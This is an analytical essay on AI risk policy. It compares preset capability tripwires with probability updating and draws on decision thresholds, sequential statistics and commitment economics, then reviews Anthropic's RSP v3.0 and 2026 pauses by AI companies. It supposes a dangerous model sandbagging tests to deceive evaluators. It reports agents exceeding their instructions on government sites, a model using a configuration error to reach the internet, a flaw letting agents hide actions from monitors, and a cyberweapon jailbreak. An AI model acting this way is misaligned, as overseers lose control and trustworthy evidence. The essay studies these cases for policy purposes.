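Neither group moved much during the study. Even learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between them by only about one point. The groups were much closer on a longer view. The sceptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40. Much of their dispute was therefore about events decades away, and a milestone due by 2030 can give them little evidence about those. A government that waited for evidence to bring the two groups together would probably still be waiting when it had to decide.

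### A forecast revised within three months

The AI Futures Project regularly publishes revised forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, estimates when AI will automate coding so fully that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up the AI.

Their simplest method needs three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, and that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the method puts full automation in May 2028.

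After weighing other evidence, Kokotajlo settled on a median of November 2027, Brendan Halstead on January 2029 and Eli Lifland on January 2030. Lifland's range was very wide, with a one in ten chance that the milestone would arrive after October 2070.

METR estimated in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a figure that high by November was below 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

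The group responded by extending several recent trends, which put a "superhuman AI researcher" (roughly, an AI for which a company would give up all its human researchers) between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept their existing model and discarded every simulated future that did not match the 1.7 figure. This is an approximate form of Bayes' rule, with the surviving simulations representing the posterior. The median date in those simulations was February 2027, but it moved later when the group also required them to match a lower estimate for May 2026.

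Before the revision, Kokotajlo, who expected such a researcher soonest among the authors, had given even odds of one arriving before 2029. Afterwards, all of them thought one would probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Because of these forecasts, they called for an urgent pause or slowdown.

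When a model gives a result less than a 4 per cent chance and it happens, that is also evidence against the model. The surviving simulations came from the edge of what the group had thought possible, and the group could reach no firm conclusion about why its model had gone wrong. In August the group was somewhat encouraged that three methods gave similar dates for automated coding, but those methods supplied only one input to a shared model, so comparing them could not reveal a fault in the rest of it. The new trend lines are not fully independent either, since several rely on data from Anthropic.

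### How much the new evidence was worth

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out, but had changed his mind by 22 November. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that people were updating too quickly. One of his objections is in effect about the likelihood ratio. Anthropic may have increased the computing power it uses for experiments faster than usual, as a company would if its researchers had become more productive. Doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress by about 24 per cent without any extra contribution from AI labour. The faster progress would then be more likely even if AI labour contributed only modestly, so it would be weaker evidence of a large contribution.

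He also objects that the evidence bears on a narrower claim than many people thought. It concerns the automation of AI research, so someone who thinks progress will stall afterwards for lack of data from other fields has no reason to change their view. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claims in a similar way but draws a stronger conclusion. He revises strongly towards early automation of AI research, and moderately towards progress then continuing to accelerate all the way to superintelligence. An adviser needs a separate ratio for each claim, because a policy that suits one may not suit the other.

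Other readers thought the revision came late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change, though he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks many were only making updates they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. If he is right, those people could have predicted the direction of their next revision, which someone who updates consistently should never be able to do.

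### Objections to updating and the replies

Disputed priors are hard to settle with evidence. In the worked example, an adviser who started at 1 per cent would finish at 3 per cent, and one who started at 40 would finish at 67. Moving a sceptic in the 2023 study from 0.12 per cent to the worried group's 20 per cent would require the odds to rise about 200-fold, which would take five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Even among the forecasters of the laboratory trial, the middle half of the initial risk estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

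Defenders can reply that good enough evidence does narrow such gaps. Parry and colleagues found that the forecasts grew notably closer once people had learned the trial's result. But the participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some of the agreement may have been deference.

The likelihood ratios are easier to criticise, because people largely make them up. If the adviser in the worked example had chosen 1.5, 2 and 0.7, the final estimate would have been 19 per cent. With 3, 5 and 0.8, it would have been 57 per cent. All of these ratios are defensible. The best reply is that tripwires rest on similar guesses. Whoever decides that a given test score should trigger safeguards has judged how strongly that score indicates danger, usually without writing the judgement down. Critics can at least challenge a stated ratio, as Tadepalli did.

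Strong evidence supports the charge that forecasters revise too slowly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and the heads of AI companies were mostly only a little too optimistic. Yet in the laboratory trial the superforecasters came closest, expecting 16 per cent of novices with AI to succeed, while the median virologist expected 40 per cent. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how well AI can do on tests and overestimated how much it could help a novice in the laboratory, so no single correction for optimism or pessimism would fix both errors.

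Excessive revision is harder to spot at the time. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the company's previous trend on a combined index of benchmarks. Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.86 to 4.28 times faster, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the new trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* works through what the faster rate would imply, then treats the jump as a probable outlier. It still gives roughly even odds that AI will be able to automate all AI research before 2028.

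Large swings in forecasts are awkward for policy even when each one is justified. Kokotajlo's median dates for advanced AI, using varying definitions, fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In early 2026, his date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A regulator that needs three years to hire and train inspectors cannot start again with each revision. To cope with this, Mowshowitz suggests rejecting any plan that works only if the crucial events come in 2027, and any plan that works only if they do not.

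The most serious weakness of probability updating is that nobody has to act on a new estimate. The biological risk study identified safeguards that would remove most of the extra risk from AI, but it did not commit any company or government to adopting them. An official who dislikes the implications of an estimate can always ask for more evidence. Defenders of this approach can answer that officials should publish in advance the probability at which action becomes worthwhile. That would make inaction easier to see, if people could agree on the number.

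## When a tripwire and an updated probability recommend the same action

An adviser who updates a probability still needs to know how high it must be before action makes sense. Suppose safeguards cost C whether or not a model is dangerous, and avert harm D if it is. If p is the probability of danger, acting costs C, and doing nothing costs p × D on average. The adviser should therefore act when:

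p > C ÷ D

If the safeguards cost 1 unit and would avert 5 units of harm if the danger is real, they are worth adopting once the probability of danger reaches 20 per cent, as in the first example of weapons advice. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost to the harm averted, so someone who puts the averted harm at 50 units should act at 2 per cent.

Doctors use the same reasoning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, and in between, the doctor should test and act on the result. The same approach shows when a capability evaluation is worth running. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of dangerous models and 30 per cent of harmless ones would pass the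 troubleshooting test. With a line at 20 per cent, the test can change the decision only if the estimate beforehand is between about 8 and 64 per cent. Below that range, even a pass leaves the estimate under the line, and above it, even a failure leaves the estimate over the line. If the test is expensive, it is worth running only within a narrower range.

### The same evidence under both methods

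In that example, the probability started at 10 per cent, and the model then passed two tests and showed no clear effect in a laboratory trial. The table compares an adviser who acts at a probability of 20 per cent with a developer whose tripwire is a pass on the troubleshooting test. The last row replaces the trial with a stronger one that would miss real help only 18 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2 instead of 0.5.

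| Latest evidence | Estimate | Adviser acting at 20% | Developer with the tripwire |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| Passes the knowledge test | 18% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| Passes the troubleshooting test | 40% | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Trial shows no clear effect | 25% | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Stronger trial shows no clear effect | 12% | Lift the safeguards | Safeguards |

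The adviser and the developer agree until the stronger trial. The adviser then stands down, while the developer keeps the safeguards because the tripwire makes no allowance for later evidence. If the stronger trial had come before the troubleshooting test, the tripwire would still have fired, but the adviser would never have acted, because the estimate would have fallen from 18 per cent to 4 and then risen to 12.

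How much this disagreement matters depends on what standing down would save. If three quarters of the cost went into building the safeguards, keeping them costs only 0.25 units, and they are worth keeping at any probability above 5 per cent. At 12 per cent, the adviser would keep them too. A tripwire without a reset rule therefore does little damage when most of the cost comes at the start, but much more when the safeguards hold back useful research every month.

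The tripwire worked in the first four rows because somebody could have calculated it from the adviser's figures. Starting from 18 per cent, any result with a likelihood ratio above about 1.1 takes the estimate past the line, and a pass has a ratio of 3. This type of tripwire is the answer to an updating problem, calculated in advance for one prior, one set of likelihood ratios and one estimate of the costs. If the safeguards cost 2.5 units, the line would move to 50 per cent and the adviser would not act on any of these results, but the tripwire would still fire.

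*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends setting tripwires roughly this way. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how capabilities lead to harm to find the capability at which the risk becomes too high. That capability would be its main trigger, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to use directly. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate. Aviation has enough data for American rules to limit the probability of certain catastrophic failures directly, to one in a billion per flight-hour. The paper warns against treating any risk threshold for AI as a strict rule, partly because a strict rule would reward companies for producing low estimates.

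### What sequential statistics proves

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed a test for deciding between two hypotheses as data come in. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios and stops when the product crosses an upper or a lower threshold. Thresholds of roughly 18 and 0.1 limit false alarms to about 5 per cent and misses to about 10 per cent. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

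Posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by this running product, so a fixed line on the product is also a fixed line on the posterior. In Wald's problem, someone who updates and someone who waits for a preset trigger can therefore follow the same rule, but they still have to choose the right line. From a prior of 10 per cent, a product of 18 gives a posterior of 67 per cent, while the adviser with a line at 20 per cent needs a product of only 2.25. If the harm were five times the cost of the safeguards, a developer that demanded ordinary scientific confidence before acting would wait far too long.

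Wald's test assumes that the danger is either present or absent throughout. In AI policy it may arrive later, as developers improve their models. Albert Shiryaev solved a problem of this kind, which *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) sets out in full. A process changes at an unknown time, and an observer wants to raise the alarm as soon as possible afterwards while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit. Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to raise the alarm as soon as the posterior probability that the change has happened reaches a fixed threshold.

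The calculation adds a step to ordinary updating to account for the chance that the danger has arrived since the last observation. Suppose an adviser puts the probability that a developer's models have become dangerous at 10 per cent, and thinks that safe models have a 2 per cent chance of becoming dangerous in any month. A month later the estimate should be 11.8 per cent even without a test. A test result three times as likely from dangerous models as from safe ones would then raise it to about 29 per cent. If every test were uninformative, the estimate would still pass 20 per cent after six months. Shiryaev's rule with a 20 per cent threshold would then raise the alarm, but a tripwire tied to a test score would not, because no test result had changed.

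Veeravalli and Banerjee show that when observations reveal almost nothing, the best rule is close to acting on a date fixed in advance.

They also show that reducing false alarms delays detection. In their simulation, the change shifts the average observation by one standard deviation, which is easy to detect. Cutting the probability of a false alarm from 12 per cent to 0.6 per cent doubled the average delay, from 7 observations to 14. In another example, the shift is a tenth as large, too small to see on a graph, and the alarm comes about 500 observations after the change. That is too long a wait for an AI developer that releases a few major models a year.

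A fixed threshold on the posterior probability limits the share of false alarms, because an alarm goes off only when the change is at least that probable. At a threshold of 95 per cent, at most 5 per cent of alarms can be false, while at 20 per cent, as many as 80 per cent can be. The lower threshold is justified, despite the many false alarms, when missing a real danger is five times as bad as installing safeguards. A government using it should tell the public beforehand that most of its alarms may turn out to be false.

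Shiryaev's rule also assumes that the change is permanent and that the problem ends with the alarm. It doesn't cover standing down, which is where the adviser and the tripwire recommended different actions in the table.

### Assumptions that fail for AI

These proofs require knowing how often dangerous and harmless models produce each test result. Shiryaev's exact result also requires independent observations and a constant, known chance of change in each period. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that the rule remains nearly optimal for many kinds of dependent data as the permitted probability of a false alarm approaches zero. This helps little when an adviser acts at a probability of 20 per cent and so tolerates many false alarms. The chance of change is also not constant if METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

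Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability is often the wrong tool for AI risk because the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. He imagines a six-sided die on which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three faces, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But only one of the six faces is known to have a star, and as many as four could have one. Lohn calls the one-in-six figure "belief" and the four-in-six figure "plausibility", and the gap between them measures ignorance.

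By Lohn's calculation, two experts might both estimate a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, one with solid evidence for that figure and the other with belief of 0.1 per cent and plausibility of 99.7 per cent. The formula C ÷ D treats them identically. In the second case, a government that acts when belief passes 20 per cent will do nothing, while one that acts when plausibility passes 20 per cent will act immediately. The mathematics does not determine which rule to use, so the government has to decide how cautious to be when it knows very little.

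The amount of damage that safeguards would avert is also uncertain. Safeguards costing $2 billion are worth their cost if the probability of harm is above 20 per cent when they would avert $10 billion of damage, or above 2 per cent when they would avert $100 billion. Few people can say with confidence which damage figure is closer to the truth.

Finally, the proofs assume that nobody is manipulating the data. Suppose a dangerous model deliberately fails the troubleshooting test a third of the times it could have passed, so that its pass rate falls from 90 per cent to 60. A failed test now justifies lowering the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 18 per cent to 11, rather than to 3. An adviser who does not know about the deception will still lower it to 3, which is far too low, and the tripwire will miss four dangerous models in ten instead of one. When these assumptions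 fail, the proofs no longer show that either method is optimal. That is not in itself an argument for tripwires, because both methods still depend on how well the tests separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

### What a yes-or-no trigger loses

Even when the tests are good, a tripwire uses only part of the information they produce. In 1951, David Blackwell proved exactly when one source of information is at least as good as another for everyone. Suppose a clerk can produce report B from report A without knowing anything else about the truth, for example by blurring numbers or merging categories. Economists call B a garbling of A. People who see A can then do at least as well as people who see B, whatever their priors and whatever is at stake. Conversely, if A is at least as good as B for everyone, B must be a garbling of A. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives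 a short proof.

A pass mark is a garbling of a test score because it merges all the scores on each side of the mark. Suppose the troubleshooting test has three bands, and a high or middle score is a pass. The pass rates are still 90 and 30 per cent.

| Score | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Estimate starting from 10% | Estimate starting from 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% | 57% | 73% |
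| Middle | 30% | 25% | 12% | 21% |
| Low | 10% | 70% | 2% | 3% |

An adviser who starts with an estimate of 10 per cent and sees the score should act only if the score is high. The average loss is then about 0.31 units, counting both the burden of safeguards and the harm they fail to avert. If the adviser learns only that the model passed, the estimate becomes 25 per cent and the adviser should act, even though many passes are middle scores. The average loss rises to 0.41 units, compared with 0.5 with no test. An adviser who starts at 18 per cent would act on both high and middle scores, so hearing only "pass" adds no loss. A trigger adds no loss if it is set exactly where the decision-maker would have changed course anyway, but it is never better than the full score.

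Blackwell's theorem often does not rank one test above another. Neither a laboratory trial nor a written exam is a garbling, or blurred version, of the other, so the better choice depends on the prior and the stakes. But a pass mark is always a garbling of the score behind it, so the theorem ranks the score at least as high. This also holds for someone who cannot settle on one prior. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) studies decision-makers who consider a set of priors and judge each action by its worst case. Its condition for ranking two experiments is looser than Blackwell's, so a full score still ranks at least as high as any pass mark derived from it.

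A person who thinks clearly, has time to look at everything and answers to nobody needs a tripwire only as a reminder of a calculation already done. Real decision-makers may be tempted to break a promise when it becomes hard to keep, and they have limited time. Blackwell's theorem assumes that processing information takes no time or effort, but a regulator watching thirty models may sensibly set a threshold and study only the models that exceed it.

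Tripwires are also easier for outsiders to check than private estimates, and they can help when the people who must agree on a policy have very different priors.

### When people with different priors can agree

People may not be able to reach agreement just by discussing the evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start with the same prior must have identical current estimates if those estimates and their rationality are common knowledge among them. The paper adds that identical priors are doubtful in practice, and that people may struggle to establish what others honestly think.

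*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 2023 study of worried and sceptical forecasters by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, supports those doubts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Afterwards each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates were still more than a hundredfold apart.

A tripwire lets people who disagree postpone the argument, and Karnofsky presents it as a compromise between them. Whether the sceptics should accept it depends on how decisive the milestone is.

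Suppose a worried official puts the probability of danger at 50 per cent and a sceptical one puts it at 1 per cent, and both accept the line of 20 per cent. They consider two possible milestones, one decisive and one weak. A dangerous model would reach each milestone 90 per cent of the time. A harmless model would reach the decisive one 0.9 per cent of the time, for a likelihood ratio of 100, and the weak one 18 per cent of the time, for a ratio of 5. The last column gives the harm each official expects the tripwire to avert, minus the expected cost of safeguards.

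| Official and milestone | Chance that it fires | Estimate if it fires | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, decisive milestone | 45% | 99% | +1.8 units |
| Sceptical, decisive milestone | 2% | 50% | +0.03 units |
| Worried, weak milestone | 54% | 83% | +1.7 units |
| Sceptical, weak milestone | 19% | 5% | −0.14 units |

Both officials should accept the decisive milestone. The sceptic thinks it will almost certainly never be reached, but agrees that reaching it would justify action. The sceptic should reject the weak milestone, because reaching it would leave their estimate at only 5 per cent and would probably be a false alarm. The sceptic should accept a milestone only if its ratio is at least about 25. Someone who started at 0.1 per cent would need a ratio of about 250.

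The worried official also gives something up. At a probability of 50 per cent, this official would act today, for an expected net benefit of 1.5 units. The decisive tripwire looks better, at 1.8 units, but only if the danger cannot cause harm before the test and the safeguards can start at once. If either condition fails, the official accepts a delay in exchange for the sceptic's consent, which may still be worthwhile if the sceptic could otherwise block any action.

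The example also assumes that both officials agree on the likelihood ratio, but the forecasters in the 2023 study disagreed. A finding by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and evade shutdown would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent, multiplying the odds by about ten. The worried group's median would have been 25 per cent with the finding and about 23 per cent without it. None of the 37 possible developments that the participants considered would have raised the median sceptic's estimate above 1.3 per cent.

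Rosenberg and colleagues suggest one reason, which is that people may picture the same milestone differently. If the milestone is an AI that resists being shut down, someone who already expects dangerous AI may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless system that meets the wording of the question on a technicality. They would therefore learn different things from the milestone. More precise wording could narrow this difference by excluding some of the harmless cases.

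People who disagree enormously about a probability can still want the same precaution if both estimates are above the threshold for acting. For an existential catastrophe, that threshold should be much lower than 20 per cent. If the harm were a thousand times the cost of a precaution, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent, and the median sceptic's estimate of 0.12 per cent would already be above it. One participant in the sceptical group wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent chance of most people dying and a 25 per cent chance.

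For dangers with a higher line, it is harder to get both agreement and early warning. A model that coaches amateurs through a full laboratory exercise provides strong evidence, but by then the developer may have no time left to build safeguards. A tripwire with a large buffer fires earlier, on a result that many harmless models would also produce, so it is less likely to persuade a sceptic. The two officials could still agree to attach a less burdensome action to the earlier tripwire. If a precaution with a burden of 0.2 units averted the same harm, its line would be 4 per cent, just below the sceptic's estimate of 5. But it would be difficult to find a precaution with so small a burden that works as well as the full safeguards.

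## What binding in advance achieves, and why pledges are dropped

Developers can easily accept a tripwire that still seems far away, but keeping to it is hard if they would rather carry on when it fires. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a planner may not choose to follow today's best plan when the time comes.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain to show why a government may drop a pledge. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams and levees. But if people build anyway, protecting them becomes the best choice, and the government pays. Builders can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement. The government ends up with houses it didn't want, even though it means well and makes the best choice at every step. The scientific background to the two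 economists' Nobel Prize (2004) applies the idea to many policy decisions, including tax rates and monetary policy.

A pledge to pause AI development can fail in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a believable pledge is immediately worth 6 units to a developer because it encourages rivals and governments to take similar steps. There is a 30 per cent chance that the tripwire will fire before the safeguards are ready. The developer would then lose 10 units by pausing, but would avert harm that it values at 7 units. In advance, the pledge is worth 6 − 0.3 × (10 − 7), or 5.1 units. Once the tripwire has fired, the developer already has the 6 units, and pausing would leave it 3 units worse off than carrying on. If rivals and governments foresee this, they will not believe the pledge, and the developer will never get the 6 units.

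The 10 units might include the danger that a less careful company takes the lead, so the developer in this example need not be greedy. It also learns nothing new between making the promise and wanting to break it. This makes it a case of time inconsistency rather than an honest change of mind, in which new evidence shows that the original plan was a mistake. Binding in advance protects against time inconsistency, but it also makes it harder to change a plan in response to new evidence.

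### How much discretion to keep

A binding rule can still allow for different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* calls a rule "activist" if it directs policymakers to respond to different circumstances in predetermined ways. An if-then commitment is a rule of this type. But nobody can list every relevant circumstance beforehand, and the person who must act may know things that the people who wrote the rule did not.

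Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied this trade-off for a person deciding how much to save. The person expects to learn more about their needs, which is a reason to keep options open, but also expects to be tempted to overspend, which is a reason to remove some. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings and, in its simplest form, lets the person decide freely above it. Halac and Yared apply similar reasoning to governments that are biased towards spending and know more than outsiders about shocks to the economy, and also find that some discretion may be worth keeping.

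For AI, the equivalent of minimum savings would be a set of safeguards that a developer must always maintain, with freedom to choose how much to add. The case for that freedom depends on the developer having private information. If outside evaluators could confirm that information, a rule could refer to it directly and leave less to the developer. Unlike overspending, which mainly harms the person who overspends, an AI catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders. That is a reason to set the minimum higher than the developer would choose for itself.

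### Two central banks and their thresholds

After the 2008 financial crisis, two central banks published unemployment thresholds. Their interest rates were already close to zero, and they wanted to encourage borrowing by promising to keep rates low. Such promises are prone to time inconsistency, since a bank may want to raise rates as soon as growth returns.

On 12 December 2012, the US Federal Reserve announced that it expected to keep its main rate between 0 and 0.25 per cent at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 per cent. This guidance applied only while the Fed forecast inflation of no more than 2.5 per cent one to two years ahead and longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. Unemployment was then just under 8 per cent. By February 2014 it had fallen to 6.7 per cent, and in March the Fed dropped the threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information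 instead. It did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5 per cent.

The Bank of England followed on 7 August 2013, when unemployment was 7.8 per cent. It undertook not to raise its rate from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment fell to 7 per cent, which it did not expect before about the middle of 2016. Three "knockouts" could end the promise early:

- the Bank judged that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was likely to be 2.5 per cent or more
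- medium-term inflation expectations were no longer well anchored
- the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, a separate body from the one that sets rates, judged that low rates posed a serious threat to financial stability that it could not otherwise contain

No knockout was triggered, but unemployment fell much faster than the Bank had forecast. In February 2014, with unemployment at 7.1 per cent, the Bank replaced the threshold with looser guidance based on spare capacity in the economy. Figures released in April put unemployment at 6.9 per cent, more than two years ahead of the forecast. The Bank did not raise rates until November 2017.

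Neither bank broke its promise by replacing its thresholds. Each had promised only to leave rates alone until unemployment reached the threshold, not to raise them afterwards. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Fed, stressed that its figures were thresholds and not triggers. An AI tripwire, by contrast, leaves the developer free until it fires and then requires a burdensome action. A developer that drops a tripwire therefore escapes the action it promised to take.

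The banks' caution proved useful. Both had treated unemployment as a sign of the economy's general health, and when it fell to the threshold, they judged the economy still too weak for higher rates. A rule that forced them to raise rates then would have made them act against their own reading of the evidence.

### From a pledge to pause to version 3.0

Anthropic's 2023 policy did require a costly action. When Anthropic replaced the policy, it said it had hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and that rivals would copy the approach. It had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. It had recognised that one company would probably be unable to provide some of the later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, and hoped that governments would be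 helping by then.

The policy changed the company's behaviour. To meet its own standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate filters for requests and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the RSP. Making them resistant required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave those departments a shared goal.

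Version 3.0 came out on 24 February 2026 without the pledge to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons. Ambiguous test results made it hard to convince outsiders that the risk was high. The political climate had turned against regulation and towards competitiveness and growth. And a single company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels. RAND's report on protecting model weights had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to satisfy by defining them differently, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Karnofsky adds that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no way to have the security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be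 similar.

Only some of this was new information. The company had learned how ambiguous its tests would be and that governments would do less than it had expected, so the rewrite was partly a correction. But the company had known from the start that it might be unable to build the later safeguards alone, and that a pause could let less careful rivals get ahead. When those risks came closer, it decided they were too great, which is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

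The pledge had contained escape clauses from the start, as Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version had a much broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then make a case to the US government for regulation. Unlike the Bank of England, which let a separate committee judge one of its knockouts, Anthropic would have decided for itself whether the condition applied.

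Version 3.0 reversed the escape clause, so stronger safeguards now depend on competitors adopting them or on Anthropic having a clear lead. The company kept all its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, provided the cost is comparable. It also promised risk reports every three to six months and describes the goals in its roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

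Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they preferred. They already doubted that the company would ever pause. Still, they expect that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. Acknowledging high risk in a report while defending the release will probably not cause the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and use Anthropic as an excuse.

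Harsher critics argued that a company has not made a commitment if it can rewrite the promise whenever it likes, because it will pause only if its leaders still think pausing is wise. Some recalled Anthropic employees assuring them that the policy was binding. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it.

Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, which is why the original proposal included escape clauses. He wanted scaling policies to push companies to improve their safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. The political will for strong regulation never appeared, and he thinks a company that paused alone in the current climate would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in future, but doubts that anyone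 can specify in advance when one would be wise. He regrets that the first RSP gave such a strong impression of unilateral commitment.

His 2024 papers support this account of his intentions, since they proposed an escape clause and relied on regulation to restrain companies in a race. But the critics' complaint is about what outsiders were entitled to rely on, and the policy still contained the pledge in May 2025. If the plan depended on regulation, Anthropic also had good reason to press for it, and Williams and Freund think the company has done less than its own argument requires.

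### Pauses and withdrawals decided case by case

Anthropic later paused without the pledge. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September 2026 that the company had halted some of its AI training. In November, Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI slowed down twice in the same period.

A published tripwire played a part in OpenAI's August slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the breach of Hugging Face and to evidence that the Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company's framework requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. But OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees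 the framework. The company also restricted its research immediately after the breach, before it announced that Astra might be at the Critical level.

OpenAI's September pause followed incidents involving its models, and no published threshold appears to have required it. The company stopped training its latest models on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's capability thresholds describe what a model can do, so an incident like this does not by itself cross one.

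The closest thing to a relevant tripwire was a rule OpenAI had published in August. If its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive, they are expected to pause the flagged activity. But the rule covers only that activity, so it did not require OpenAI to stop training all its latest models.

OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left it to decide when to end the pause. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement. Reuters also describes a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The reviewers found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have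 used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The US government had published even less of a standard before it acted. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models worldwide.

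In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the order a "standardless export letter" and gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. If Anthropic's account is right, a published threshold based on capabilities would have applied to GPT-5.5 too.

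The government also did not follow its usual checks. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order had no interagency review, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress none was necessary. Shortly before, an executive order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of advanced models. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that the letter imposed exactly that kind of licensing. The progressive Center for American Progress likewise sees an emerging licensing system that is voluntary only in name.

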